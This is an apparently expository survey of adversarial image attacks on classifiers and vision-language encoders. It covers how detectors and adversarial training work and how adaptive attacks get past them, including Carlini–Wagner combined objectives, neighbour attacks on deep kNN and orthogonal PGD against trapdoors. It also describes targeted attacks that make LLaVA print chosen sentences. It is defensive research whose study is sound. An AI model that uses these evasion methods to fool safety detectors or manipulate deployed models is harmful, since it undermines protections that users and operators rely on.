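- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but can't inspect it. This attacker trains a similar detector on other data, attacks that one and hopes that the images transfer.
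- A perfect-knowledge attacker can read the detector's weights as well as the classifier's.

The perfect-knowledge attacker needs a single objective that covers both networks. Against detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner added an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier's list of labels:

```
score of "adversarial" = (detector's output + 1) × highest score of any ordinary label
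```

A classifier and a detector can be combined into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score is the classifier's highest score multiplied by one plus the detector's output. The detector's output is above 0 for suspicious images. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 8 and "car" 5. If the detector's output is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 12 and wins. If it is −0.5, "adversarial" scores 4 and "dog" wins. An ordinary label attack on the combined network, aimed at "dog", therefore finds images that the classifier calls a dog and the detector passes.

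The table shows five of the ten detectors. The last column compares the average size of the change the attack needed with and without the detector.

| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label (MNIST) | Caught 98.5% | Always succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| Second network reading an inner layer (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | Evaded it, with changes 34% larger |
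| Li and Li, first layer only (MNIST) | Caught 62%, with 37% false alarms | Not tested |
| Density of training images in the last hidden layer (MNIST) | Caught them | Evaded it, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement between randomly thinned copies of the network (MNIST) | Caught 75% | 98% succeeded, with changes 80% larger |

Carlini and Wagner defeated every detector they attacked with full knowledge of how it worked. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images stayed invisible even for the randomly thinned networks, where they had to be five times larger. On MNIST, the two largest increases made the changes nearly visible.

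Some of the traces were artifacts of the dataset. One detector relied on adversarial digits having unusual values in the last PCA directions of the image itself. Those directions consist almost entirely of the border pixels, which are always black in MNIST and which attacks brighten slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference vanished there. The density detector, which reads only the last hidden layer, failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of adversarial images had a higher density score than the photographs they came from, and so looked more typical of their class.

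Carlini and Wagner tested Li and Li's statistics only with the zero-knowledge attack, using SVMs trained on images from the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the first layer's SVM caught 56% of adversarial images and raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner also report that the full cascade raised false alarms on 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but these two figures probably don't apply to Li and Li's design. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it, while Li and Li's accepts an image as soon as any stage clears it. Adding stages raises the false alarm rate under the first rule and lowers it under the second. The single-layer results don't depend on this rule, and they suggest that the statistics are poor at distinguishing the stronger attack's images from ordinary ones. However, those results come from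 small images, and Li and Li designed the detector for ImageNet.

The other idea was to blur each image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it. Li and Li found that this restored the correct label to the top five guesses for 73% of the adversarial images they tested, compared with 86.5% for unaltered images. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the blur is one more convolutional layer at the front of the network. When they attacked the network with this layer included, the changes to the images didn't have to be any larger than without it.

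### Why the attacker must know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector should attack it with full knowledge of how it works. But a failed attack may mean only that the researchers chose a poor objective. In Carlini and Wagner's first attack of this kind on the randomly thinned networks, the detector still caught 60% of the images because the combined objective changed too abruptly for the search to work well. They then looked for images that many thinned copies would all give the same wrong label, and 98% of these succeeded.

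They also ask for the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 1%, because a useless detector can still have high accuracy. Even 1% may be too high in practice. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for each real attack it catches.

A theoretical result by Tramèr, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), gives another reason to doubt strong claims. Suppose that a detector and a classifier together handle a photograph x perfectly. The detector passes x and the classifier labels it correctly, and every image within a distance ε of x either fails the detector or gets the correct label. Now take an altered image x′ within ε/2 of x, and label it as follows:

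1. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that passes the detector. At least one exists, because x itself is in range.
2. Give x′ the label of the image found. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct.

This procedure is far too slow to run, but it is a classifier that resists every change up to ε/2. So if a detector works against all attacks up to ε, such a classifier must exist. Researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, so near-perfect detection results are more likely to come from testing on weak attacks than from a detector that works against all of them.

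### What a matched layer hides

Feature adversaries pose a more specific problem. Let D be any detector that reads only layer k. Its score for an image I is D(φ_k(I)). If the attacker has matched the guide exactly in that layer, then

```
D(φ_k(I)) = D(φ_k(I_g))
```

The detector has to pass both the adversarial image and its guide or flag both. The guide is an ordinary photograph, so flagging it is a false alarm. This holds for any function D, so a better choice of statistics or a larger detector can't help. In a network whose layers form a simple chain, it also holds for a detector that reads any layers after k.

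Feature adversaries copy the guide's filter outputs only approximately, so a detector could in principle respond to the remaining difference. It would have to react to a small difference in one direction while ignoring the much larger differences between ordinary photographs. Sabour and colleagues looked for such a difference in Caffenet with neighbour and Gaussian tests, and found that feature adversaries looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood. An attacker can also include the detector's score in the objective and remove whatever the detector responds to.

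A detector that also reads early layers is harder to fool. In Caffenet, the usual pixel limit of 10 gave a distance ratio of 0.12 in FC7 but only 0.66 in Conv2. A car image altered within that limit to match a dog image would therefore have late-layer outputs like the dog's and early-layer outputs still largely like the car's. Ordinary photographs shouldn't show this mismatch, so the detector can still use it as a signal.

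The weakness in this argument is that an attacker doesn't have to match the early layer. The detector must turn Conv2's 186,624 outputs into a verdict, for example by finding the nearest training images or by running a small network on them. The attacker only has to get the wrong verdict, which may take a much smaller change to the image than copying the outputs, just as changing an image's label takes a smaller change than copying another image's features. How much protection the early layers give therefore depends on how easily an attacker can change the verdict.

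### Neighbours in every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a classifier that checks every layer. It takes an already trained network and works as follows:

1. Store each layer's outputs for all the training images, with their labels.
2. For a new image, find the 75 training images with the most similar outputs in each layer, by cosine distance.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
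4. Compare this count with the counts for several hundred ordinary images set aside earlier, and work out what fraction of them had a count at least as high.
5. Choose the label with the largest fraction. That fraction is the image's credibility.

For example, an attacker might alter a handwritten six so that a four-layer network classifies it as a five. If the system finds 75 neighbours in each layer, and 5, 50, 70 and 75 of them in successive layers are fives, then 100 of the 300 neighbours disagree with the label "five". If only 15 of 750 ordinary images had 100 or more neighbours that disagreed with their own label, the altered image's credibility is 0.02, and the system can reject it.

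The neighbour method hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. On photographs of house numbers (the SVHN collection), the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the plain network's accuracy to 4.7%, but the neighbour method still labelled 80.5% of the attacked images correctly. Against a repeated gradient attack, which pushes images further past the boundary between labels, it labelled only 17.9% correctly. Papernot and McDaniel also found, on photographs of traffic signs, that the neighbours of adversarial images in the early layers had a greater number of different labels than the neighbours of ordinary images, which fits the idea that the layers disagree.

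They then tried the feature adversary as an adaptive attack, which makes this one of the few detectors to have faced it. They targeted the first convolutional layer, reasoning that an image that matched the guide there would also share its neighbours in every later layer. For the guide, they used the training image from another class whose first-layer outputs were closest to the source's. On SVHN, 70.0% of the images fooled the system when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of 255 levels. On MNIST, 19.6% did with a limit of 0.3, or about 77 levels.

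In Papernot and McDaniel's SVHN examples, the altered digits are ambiguous to a person or have plainly turned into the wrong digit. This supports the claim that matching an early layer takes visible changes. They concluded that the method was robust to the adaptive attacks they considered.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, thought that this attack did more than it had to. The attacker doesn't need the guide's outputs. They only need enough training images of the wrong class among the neighbours, and it doesn't matter how close a neighbour is once it is among the nearest 75. So they chose 75 training images x_i from one wrong class and solved this problem:

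```
minimise     sum, over images i and layers k, of  σ(‖φ_k(x_i) − φ_k(I)‖ − η_k)
subject to   the limit on pixel changes
```

Here η_k is the typical distance to the 75th neighbour in layer k, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. With the steepness that Sitawarin and Wagner used, an image 0.5 inside the cutoff contributes 0.12 and one 0.5 outside contributes 0.88. Moving closer to an image that is already well inside gains almost nothing, so the search uses its pixel changes to approach images still outside, whereas a feature attack would keep using them to make a closer copy.

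They rebuilt the system for MNIST with the original settings and compared the two attacks. Except in the first row, the credibility values in the table are averages over the images that fooled the system.

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Size of change | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | – | 0.66 |
| First-layer feature adversary | 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| Neighbour attack | 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 3.5 | 0.10 |
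| First-layer feature adversary | Euclidean size of about 3.5 | 50.0% | 3.4 | 0.14 |
| Neighbour attack | Euclidean size of about 3.5 | 0.6% | 3.4 | 0.38 |

At the same total size of change, the feature adversary fooled the system on about half the digits, while the neighbour attack fooled it on nearly all of them. The earlier test therefore made the defence look much stronger than it was. A per-pixel limit of 0.2 is about 51 levels, far above the 10 that Sabour and colleagues used for photographs. A few of the altered digits would look ambiguous to a person. Sitawarin and Wagner tested only MNIST and expected other images to be easier to attack.

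The layers still disagreed after the attack. In the example shown, a six altered to pass as a five, the neighbours in the first layer were generally sixes and almost all those in the last layer were fives. The method failed to use this disagreement because it adds up the votes of all layers, so even complete disagreement in the first layer affects only a quarter of the votes. Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 would catch many of the attacks, but 28% of the adversarial images at the 0.2 limit would get through, and accuracy on ordinary digits would fall from 98.8% to 91.2%. Some ordinary digits evidently have neighbours that disagree about as much as those of attacked digits. The attack also wasn't specifically designed to raise credibility.

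### Trapdoors

Shan and others, the group that later made Glaze, tried to plant a trace instead of looking for one. Their defence, which they describe in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), works in three steps:

1. During training, add a chosen pattern to some of the images and teach the network to give them a particular label. This pattern is the trapdoor.
2. Record the average outputs of an inner layer for images with the pattern. This list is the trapdoor's signature.
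3. For each new image, compute the cosine similarity between its outputs in that layer and the signature, and flag the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

A label attack follows the gradient towards the wrong label. The trapdoor's planted pattern is the quickest route there, so the finished image has inner outputs that resemble the trapdoor's signature. Shan and others reported near-perfect detection of the strongest attacks then known.

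The defence relies on attackers taking the shortcut. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found adversarial images that avoided the shortcut within the original limits on the size of the change. The baseline version of the detector caught none of them, and its AUC fell to 0.02. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the adversarial images nearly always scored as less suspicious than ordinary ones. Carlini also released a screen recording of the whole attack, which took two and a half hours.

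Shan and others had given Carlini early access to their code. They responded by adding more layers to the detector and making it ignore a random selection of units when it computes the signature and the similarity. They acknowledge in their published paper that such attacks weaken trapdoors.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) attacked a version of the defence with this randomness on CIFAR-10, at a pixel limit of 8. In adaptive attacks, a step that helps fool the classifier can commonly make the detector more likely to flag the image, and a step that helps evade the detector can make the classifier harder to fool. This attack removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If the classifier's gradient is (3, 4) and the detector's is (1, 0), the step towards the wrong label becomes (0, 4), which leaves the detector's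 score unchanged to a first approximation. Shan and others confirmed that the resulting images evaded their detector.

A feature adversary should also get past a trapdoor, although these studies didn't test this. Its inner outputs are close to those of an ordinary guide photograph, so their similarity to the trapdoor's signature should be about as low as the guide's. The attacker doesn't need to know the trapdoor exists, because the search never aims for a label.

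### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Several recent detectors use differences between layers. Yun and Masukawa (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, assume that an adversarial change grows sharply over a few consecutive layers, while an ordinary image's outputs develop more evenly. Their detector computes two scores. One measures inconsistency between intermediate layers, and the other measures how unstable the network's final scores are when the image changes slightly. The detector needs only ordinary images to set up, and it adds much less computation than methods that use a second encoder or search a reference set. Yun and Masukawa claim strong detection of standard attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They studied adaptive attacks separately and do not claim strong detection of those attacks in their summary.

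Feature adversaries only partly fit the assumption. An attacker who matches the guide at layer k must cause a large shift somewhere before that layer, but can spread it over several layers by adding their outputs to the objective.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that read both images and text, which attackers fool by copying a guide's embedding. It uses sparse autoencoders, as Gorton and Lewis did, to look for features that adversarial images tend to activate. In tests on attacks it had not trained on, the first block of the vision encoder worked well by itself and deeper blocks missed more attacks. The layer argument predicts this, since the earliest layers are the hardest to copy. Adding a layer from the end of the image pathway still improved the results, and a combination of three layers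 did best. With only 10 adversarial images and 800 ordinary ones as examples, the detector reached an F1 score of about 80%, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. That score comes from existing attacks, and an attacker who knew which features the detector checked could try to avoid activating them.

Other papers report excellent results against attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses a network's deep features and matches or beats older detectors in simple settings, such as CIFAR-10 images altered by one-step or repeated gradient attacks. Its other tests use the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool and an attack that works through an image generator, all aimed at the classifier.

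*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from the image itself, such as how much of its detail is very fine and which way its edges run. It doesn't use the network, so copying a layer's outputs can't directly hide an altered image from it. Its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when it was trained and tested on the same attack. On attacks it had not trained on, the average accuracies of its three versions ranged from 92% to 98%. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner's study, but its main experiments cover only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. It also includes a proof that a flat boundary can separate an image from its altered version. That is true of any two different points, and it doesn't show that one boundary can separate all ordinary images from all altered ones.

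*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Its detector reads four stages of a network, from early to late, and scores the similarities between them. The design is meant to let an operator keep the detector after replacing the network it protects. Moving the detector to a new network without adjustment gave an AUC of 0.30, worse than guessing. Retraining the part that connects it to the new network raised the AUC to 0.877. At a fixed threshold, the detector was right 70.8% of the time. The attacks, with a pixel limit of 8, cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%.

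| Attack on classifier and detector together | Steps | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One signed step (FGSM) | 1 | 0.836 |
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini–Wagner-style objective | 40 | 0.885 |
| Repeated steps with adjusted step size (APGD-style) | 100 | 0.912 |

The attacks with more steps were easier to detect, which suggests a problem with the search, since an attacker with 100 steps could always stop after one. The likely cause is the objective, which gives equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector throughout. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the search can keep raising its error even when this makes the image easier to detect. An attack that instead spent its remaining steps on the detector would probably succeed more often, as the improved attack on the thinned networks did in 2017. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave stronger adaptive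 attacks to future work, so 0.877 is better read as an upper estimate of how well the detector would resist a determined attacker.

Some detectors save computation by scoring only the classifier's final outputs. *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out that such scores need no extra feature extractor but may miss adversarial images that the classifier confidently mislabels. A feature adversary whose filter outputs closely match those of a confidently classified guide image should be one of these, because its final outputs are nearly the same as the guide's.

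## Networks trained or proved to resist the attack

Besides using a detector to try to reject attacked images, developers can change the network itself so that small pixel changes don't move its filter outputs very far. Some train the network on attacked images. Others build it so that they can prove a limit on how far its outputs move. This gives stronger assurance, but so far the proofs cover only tiny pixel changes.

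### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

```
minimise, over the weights:   the average, over training images x with label y, of
                              the largest loss(z, y) for any image z within δ of x
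```

The inner problem is a label attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on its results. Madry and others gave adversarial training this form in 2017. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each one with a few gradient steps, often seven or ten, and keep the result within the limit.
3. Update the weights once to lower the loss on the attacked images, then discard those images.

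The attacks have to be recomputed at each update because the network has changed. With seven attack steps, an update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly before an attack and 0.1% after it. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 57.9% correctly before and 35.2% after. The attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about the same as changing every colour value by 2 levels out of 255.

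### Holding a representation in place

An encoder has no label to protect, but the same idea applies to its output. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced the loss with a distance between representations. Their method, FARE, starts from a trained encoder, φ_original, and adjusts a copy of it, φ:

```
minimise, over the weights of φ:   the average, over training images x, of
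                                   the largest ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖² for any z within δ of x
```

FARE reverses the feature adversary's problem. It searches, without a guide image, for the image whose representation is furthest from where it should be, then changes the encoder to bring that representation back.

Keeping representations in place limits how well anyone can copy a guide. By the triangle inequality,

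```
distance ratio  ≥  1 − (furthest move within the pixel limit) / (distance from source to guide)
```

In the two-filter example, a pixel limit of 4 lets an attacker move the layer's outputs by at most 400. The guide's outputs are 632 away, so the distance ratio can't fall below 0.37, and the best image reaches 0.45. If training cut the maximum move to 200, the ratio couldn't fall below 0.68. With FARE, the maximum move is at most twice the largest distance in the formula, because the outputs for the altered and unaltered images both lie within that distance of φ_original(x). But FARE only estimates the largest distance with a ten-step search, so the bound gives reason to expect resistance but doesn't prove it.

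The formula compares φ(z) with the original encoder's output because, if it compared φ(z) only with φ(x), an encoder that gave the same output for every picture would score perfectly. Staying close to the original also lets developers put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest of it. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound for classifiers that compare images with text by cosine similarity. If the original representation has length 10 and the new one differs from it by 0.5, the similarity to any text changes by at most 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1.

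### FARE and TeCoA

An earlier method, TeCoA, uses labels. Mao and others (2023) turned CLIP into an ImageNet classifier by comparing each image with "A photo of" followed by each class name, then trained the image encoder adversarially on that classifier's loss.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this training. It uses only the ImageNet class names as text, so it can distort how images relate to all other text. The loss also uses cosine similarity, so training can freely change a representation's magnitude, which matters to a language model that takes the unnormalized representation as input.

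They compared both methods on the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, with ten attack steps per update and two passes through ImageNet. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The accuracy figures below are averages over 13 image collections that the fine-tuning didn't use. The caption figures are CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model that answers questions about images, with its own image encoder replaced by each one compared.

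| Encoder | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, attack limit 4 | Captions, ordinary images | Captions, attack limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at limit 2 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE, trained at limit 2 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at limit 4 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at limit 4 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

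FARE's clearest advantage is on ordinary images, where it loses much less accuracy than TeCoA. Its lead in classification under attack is less certain. One of the 13 collections, PCAM, consists of yes-or-no questions about tissue samples, and the FARE encoder trained at limit 4 scores 50% on it with or without an attack, the same score it would get by always giving one answer. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA both average about 31% at limit 4. TeCoA is also better on ImageNet, the collection whose labels it was trained on.

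Some losses were also much larger than the averages. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original encoder to 18.3% with FARE at limit 4. LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. Its score on a test of this fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

With full access to LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks to make it produce each of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 images. All 150 attacks succeeded against the original encoder, even at limit 2. None of the 150 succeeded at limit 4 against either encoder trained at that limit, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The attacks ran for 10,000 steps because much shorter ones were far less successful even against the undefended model.

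Images made to spoil LLaVA's captions with the original encoder also stopped working after a robust encoder replaced it. The caption score on these images rose from 3.1 to 105.3. This matters for the transfer attacks on commercial models, which are made using ordinary open encoders, although an attacker could also use a robust one.

These tests measure answers and labels, not how close an attacked representation came to that of another image, so the distance ratio for a FARE encoder is unknown. The encoder's output still moves, since an attack at limit 4 cuts the caption score by more than half. All the training used limits of 2 and 4, whereas Sabour and colleagues allowed 10.

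### Copying a guide in a robust network

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* directly tests the feature attack on two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, using a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The attack tries to copy the outputs of the last layer before the class scores, under a limit on the Euclidean size of the change to the image.

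In the ordinary network, the attack came close to the guide's representation with only a small change to the source image. In the robust network, it could not get close until the limit on that change was much larger than the one used in training. When the researchers effectively removed the limit and ran the search for 10,000 steps, it found a match, but the resulting image looked like the guide. This also happened with guides from classes the network had never trained on. Under a tight limit, the match was poor, and recognisable features of the guide still appeared in the image.

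An attacker who needs an unsuspicious picture therefore does worse against such a network, because the picture copies the guide's features less closely and the guide starts to become visible in it. The robust CLIP encoders mentioned earlier behave similarly, since images that match an original's embedding look like recognisable versions of it.

A robust network doesn't confuse a car with a dog after an invisible change, but it may still sort pictures differently from a person. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion after examining 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. The 2019 paper, by contrast, leans toward the view that robust networks see as people do.

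### Training against changes that people can't see

A network trained against one kind of change often stays vulnerable to others. Laidlaw and colleagues trained against their LPIPS-bounded attack, hoping to cover every change that people wouldn't notice. The formula for adversarial training stays the same, except that z may be any image within a set LPIPS distance of x. Training uses a faster version of the attack, which sometimes produces images outside that distance.

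They then tested classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes with five other attacks: two that make limited changes to the pixels, one that shifts the image's geometry, one that changes its colours and one that works through JPEG compression. An image counted as correct only if the classifier classified it correctly under all five.

| Training | Ordinary images | Pixel-limited attack | All five attacks |
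|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, pixel limit | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, LPIPS limit | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% |

The researchers used none of the five attacks when training the classifier with LPIPS. Its accuracy against the pixel-limited attack was about ten points lower than that of a classifier trained specifically against that attack, and it lost much more accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers' own LPIPS-bounded attack still fooled it almost every time.

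An LPIPS limit can exclude feature adversaries, so a network trained this way may never train on them. This is likely for the version in the table, where the network being trained also measures the LPIPS distance. Measuring distance with a separate network avoids the problem as long as the image leaves that second network's outputs nearly unchanged. The version with a separate network scored 25.5% against all five attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't try to copy a guide image's outputs in either network.

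### Robustness that vanished under stronger attacks

Because training only approximates the worst case, a network can learn to defeat the search and stay easy to fool. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) is the best-known case close to this subject. Logits are the scores a classifier gives each class before it converts them to probabilities, so they form the network's last representation. The method trains on the usual loss and adds a penalty on the distance between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version:

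```
loss on x  +  λ · distance( logits of x,  logits of the attacked version of x )
```

The method's developers claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks that aimed for a chosen label and changed each pixel by at most 16, compared with 1.5% for plain adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network and measured 0.6% accuracy, with the network giving the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. They used an existing kind of attack with more steps. Raising the number of steps in the developers' own test from 20 to 100 greatly lowered the accuracy, and the final version ran for up to 1,000. The developers accepted the result for the released network but said their figures came from other, unpublished networks.

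Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier. Gradient steps then progress more slowly, so a short attack stops before it succeeds, but a longer one still works. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also from 2018, makes the same diagnosis.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticise logit pairing's training for including ordinary images in the loss and for using attacks aimed at particular wrong labels, where adversarial training would look for the largest loss of any kind. Logit pairing also differs from FARE in how it chose its images. It used a label attack, which doesn't necessarily find the images whose logits move furthest, while FARE searches for the image that maximises the same distance it then reduces.

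In 2021 Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, attacked robust classifiers through their inner layers. Their attack works as follows:

1. Freeze the network and train a small classifier on each inner block. It averages each filter's map to one number and computes class scores from those averages.
2. Pick the block that is easiest to attack, usually the second to last.
3. Search for an image that raises a weighted sum of two losses, one from that block's small classifier and one from the network's real output. Try several weightings.
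4. Once the small classifier gives a wrong label, drop it and concentrate on the real output.

They tested 20 published defences on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 8. The table shows six, with their accuracy as reported by their developers, under AutoAttack, and under the strongest version of LAFEAT.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Reported under attack | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
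| Manifold regularisation | 90.8% | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 93.3% | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% | 35.1% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.9% |

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow gradients, one looks for the smallest change that works, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack had already broken most of the defences that LAFEAT broke, so the table shows that the reported figures came from weak tests, not that inner layers were the hidden weakness of these networks. Inner layers did make the search faster, and in Yu and colleagues' comparison of their four techniques, adding an inner layer helped most.

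Feature scattering, which resembles FARE, searches for images whose features lie as far as possible from the original's and trains the classifier on them. Its accuracy fell from 60.6% to 35.9%, so training against attacks on the representation does not by itself ensure robustness. FARE has faced stronger tests than feature scattering had when it was published, but FARE's classification tests used only the first two attacks in AutoAttack, both based on gradients.

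Yu and colleagues also applied adversarial training to both the inner classifiers and the output. Accuracy under their attack rose from 41.05% to 41.26%. They took this as a sign that robust inner layers help, but a 0.2-point difference between a single pair of networks is too small to show that.

### Current figures and what they cost

AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool used by RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers. RobustBench limits pixel changes to 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

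The best classifiers have improved a lot since 2021. *MeanSparse* (Amini and others, 2024) reported record accuracy under attack of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet, up 1.6 and 2.6 points from the previous records. After adversarial training, the method replaces any filter output close to that filter's average with the average, which removes small shifts around it. The ImageNet network, a large transformer called Swin-L, classifies about 79% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with about 86% for the same design without adversarial training.

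*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also combines adversarial training with an added step that works on filter outputs. It reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack with three training methods, and a modest drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

A high score of this kind is also evidence of resistance to feature adversaries, because an image that closely copies a guide in a late layer also gets the guide's label. If no allowed change can make the network mislabel a photograph, none can make the photograph closely match a guide from another class in the last layers. The converse doesn't hold, so a copy may or may not be possible for the 38% of ImageNet photographs that AutoAttack caused the network to mislabel.

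Robust encoders have improved more slowly. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) compares several on 15 image collections under AutoAttack. Average accuracy is 37.6% for TeCoA, 37.2% for FARE, 43.9% for the new method and 2.7% for the original CLIP. The test was probably milder than Schlarmann and colleagues', since the original CLIP got 16% on one collection where they found 0% at limit 2.

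Figures from different papers don't agree well. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports an average of 26.6% for TeCoA at limit 1, on a similar list of collections. The paper's own method is 23.8% more accurate than FARE under attack and 3.4% less accurate on ordinary images.

All of these encoders lose some accuracy on ordinary images. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review, lists TeCoA's main faults as a notable drop in ordinary accuracy and weak resistance to larger changes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes the loss to fine-tuning on a classification dataset such as ImageNet, which differs greatly from the image-text pairs that CLIP learned from. It proposes making the adversarial fine-tuning resemble the original training.

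The losses extend to difficult pictures that nobody has tampered with. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP models on classifying such pictures, marking out objects in them and answering questions about them, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. An operator who expects few attackers may reasonably keep ordinary CLIP.

The method has hardly changed. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and puts it into LLaVA, partly because this saves computation. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large models that process images and text rely on CLIP's encoder, and adversarial training from scratch takes a great deal of computation.

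### Proving how far an output can move

A certificate proves that no adversarial image exists within a stated limit. Most certificates cover a classifier's label. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends them to any output for which a distance can be defined, including a layer's representation.

Their method wraps an existing network f in random noise:

1. Make thousands of copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and run each copy through f.
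2. Return the output that has the smallest median distance to all the others. This is roughly the centre of the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs.
3. Make a fresh set of noisy copies and find a radius R around that centre that holds nearly all of their outputs.

The proof uses a property of Gaussian noise. If 98.3% of the noisy outputs for the original image lie in a ball of radius R around their centre, and an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 2σ, at least 55% of the new noisy outputs must still lie in that ball, whatever the network computes. The ball around the new centre contains half of the new outputs and has a radius of at most R. Since 55% and 50% total more than 100%, the two balls share at least one point, so their centres are at most 2R apart. Step 2 finds the centre only approximately, which raises the bound to 3R.

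Because the outputs are sampled, R includes a margin for an unlucky sample. With 10,000 copies, R must cover all but about five of the outputs, and the guarantee then holds with 99% probability.

Their clearest example is MTCNN, a face detector that draws a box around a face. In the median case across fifty celebrity photographs, no change with a Euclidean size of up to 0.2 can make the smoothed detector's box overlap the original box by less than 80%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Some photographs had a looser guarantee.

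That radius is very small compared with the changes in a feature adversary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing all 154,587 colour values of a Caffenet input by 10 levels gives a Euclidean size of 15.4, which is 77 times the certified 0.2. A change of size 0.2 could alter 26 of those values by 10 levels, or all of them by about an eighth of one level, which is too small to record in an image file that stores whole numbers.

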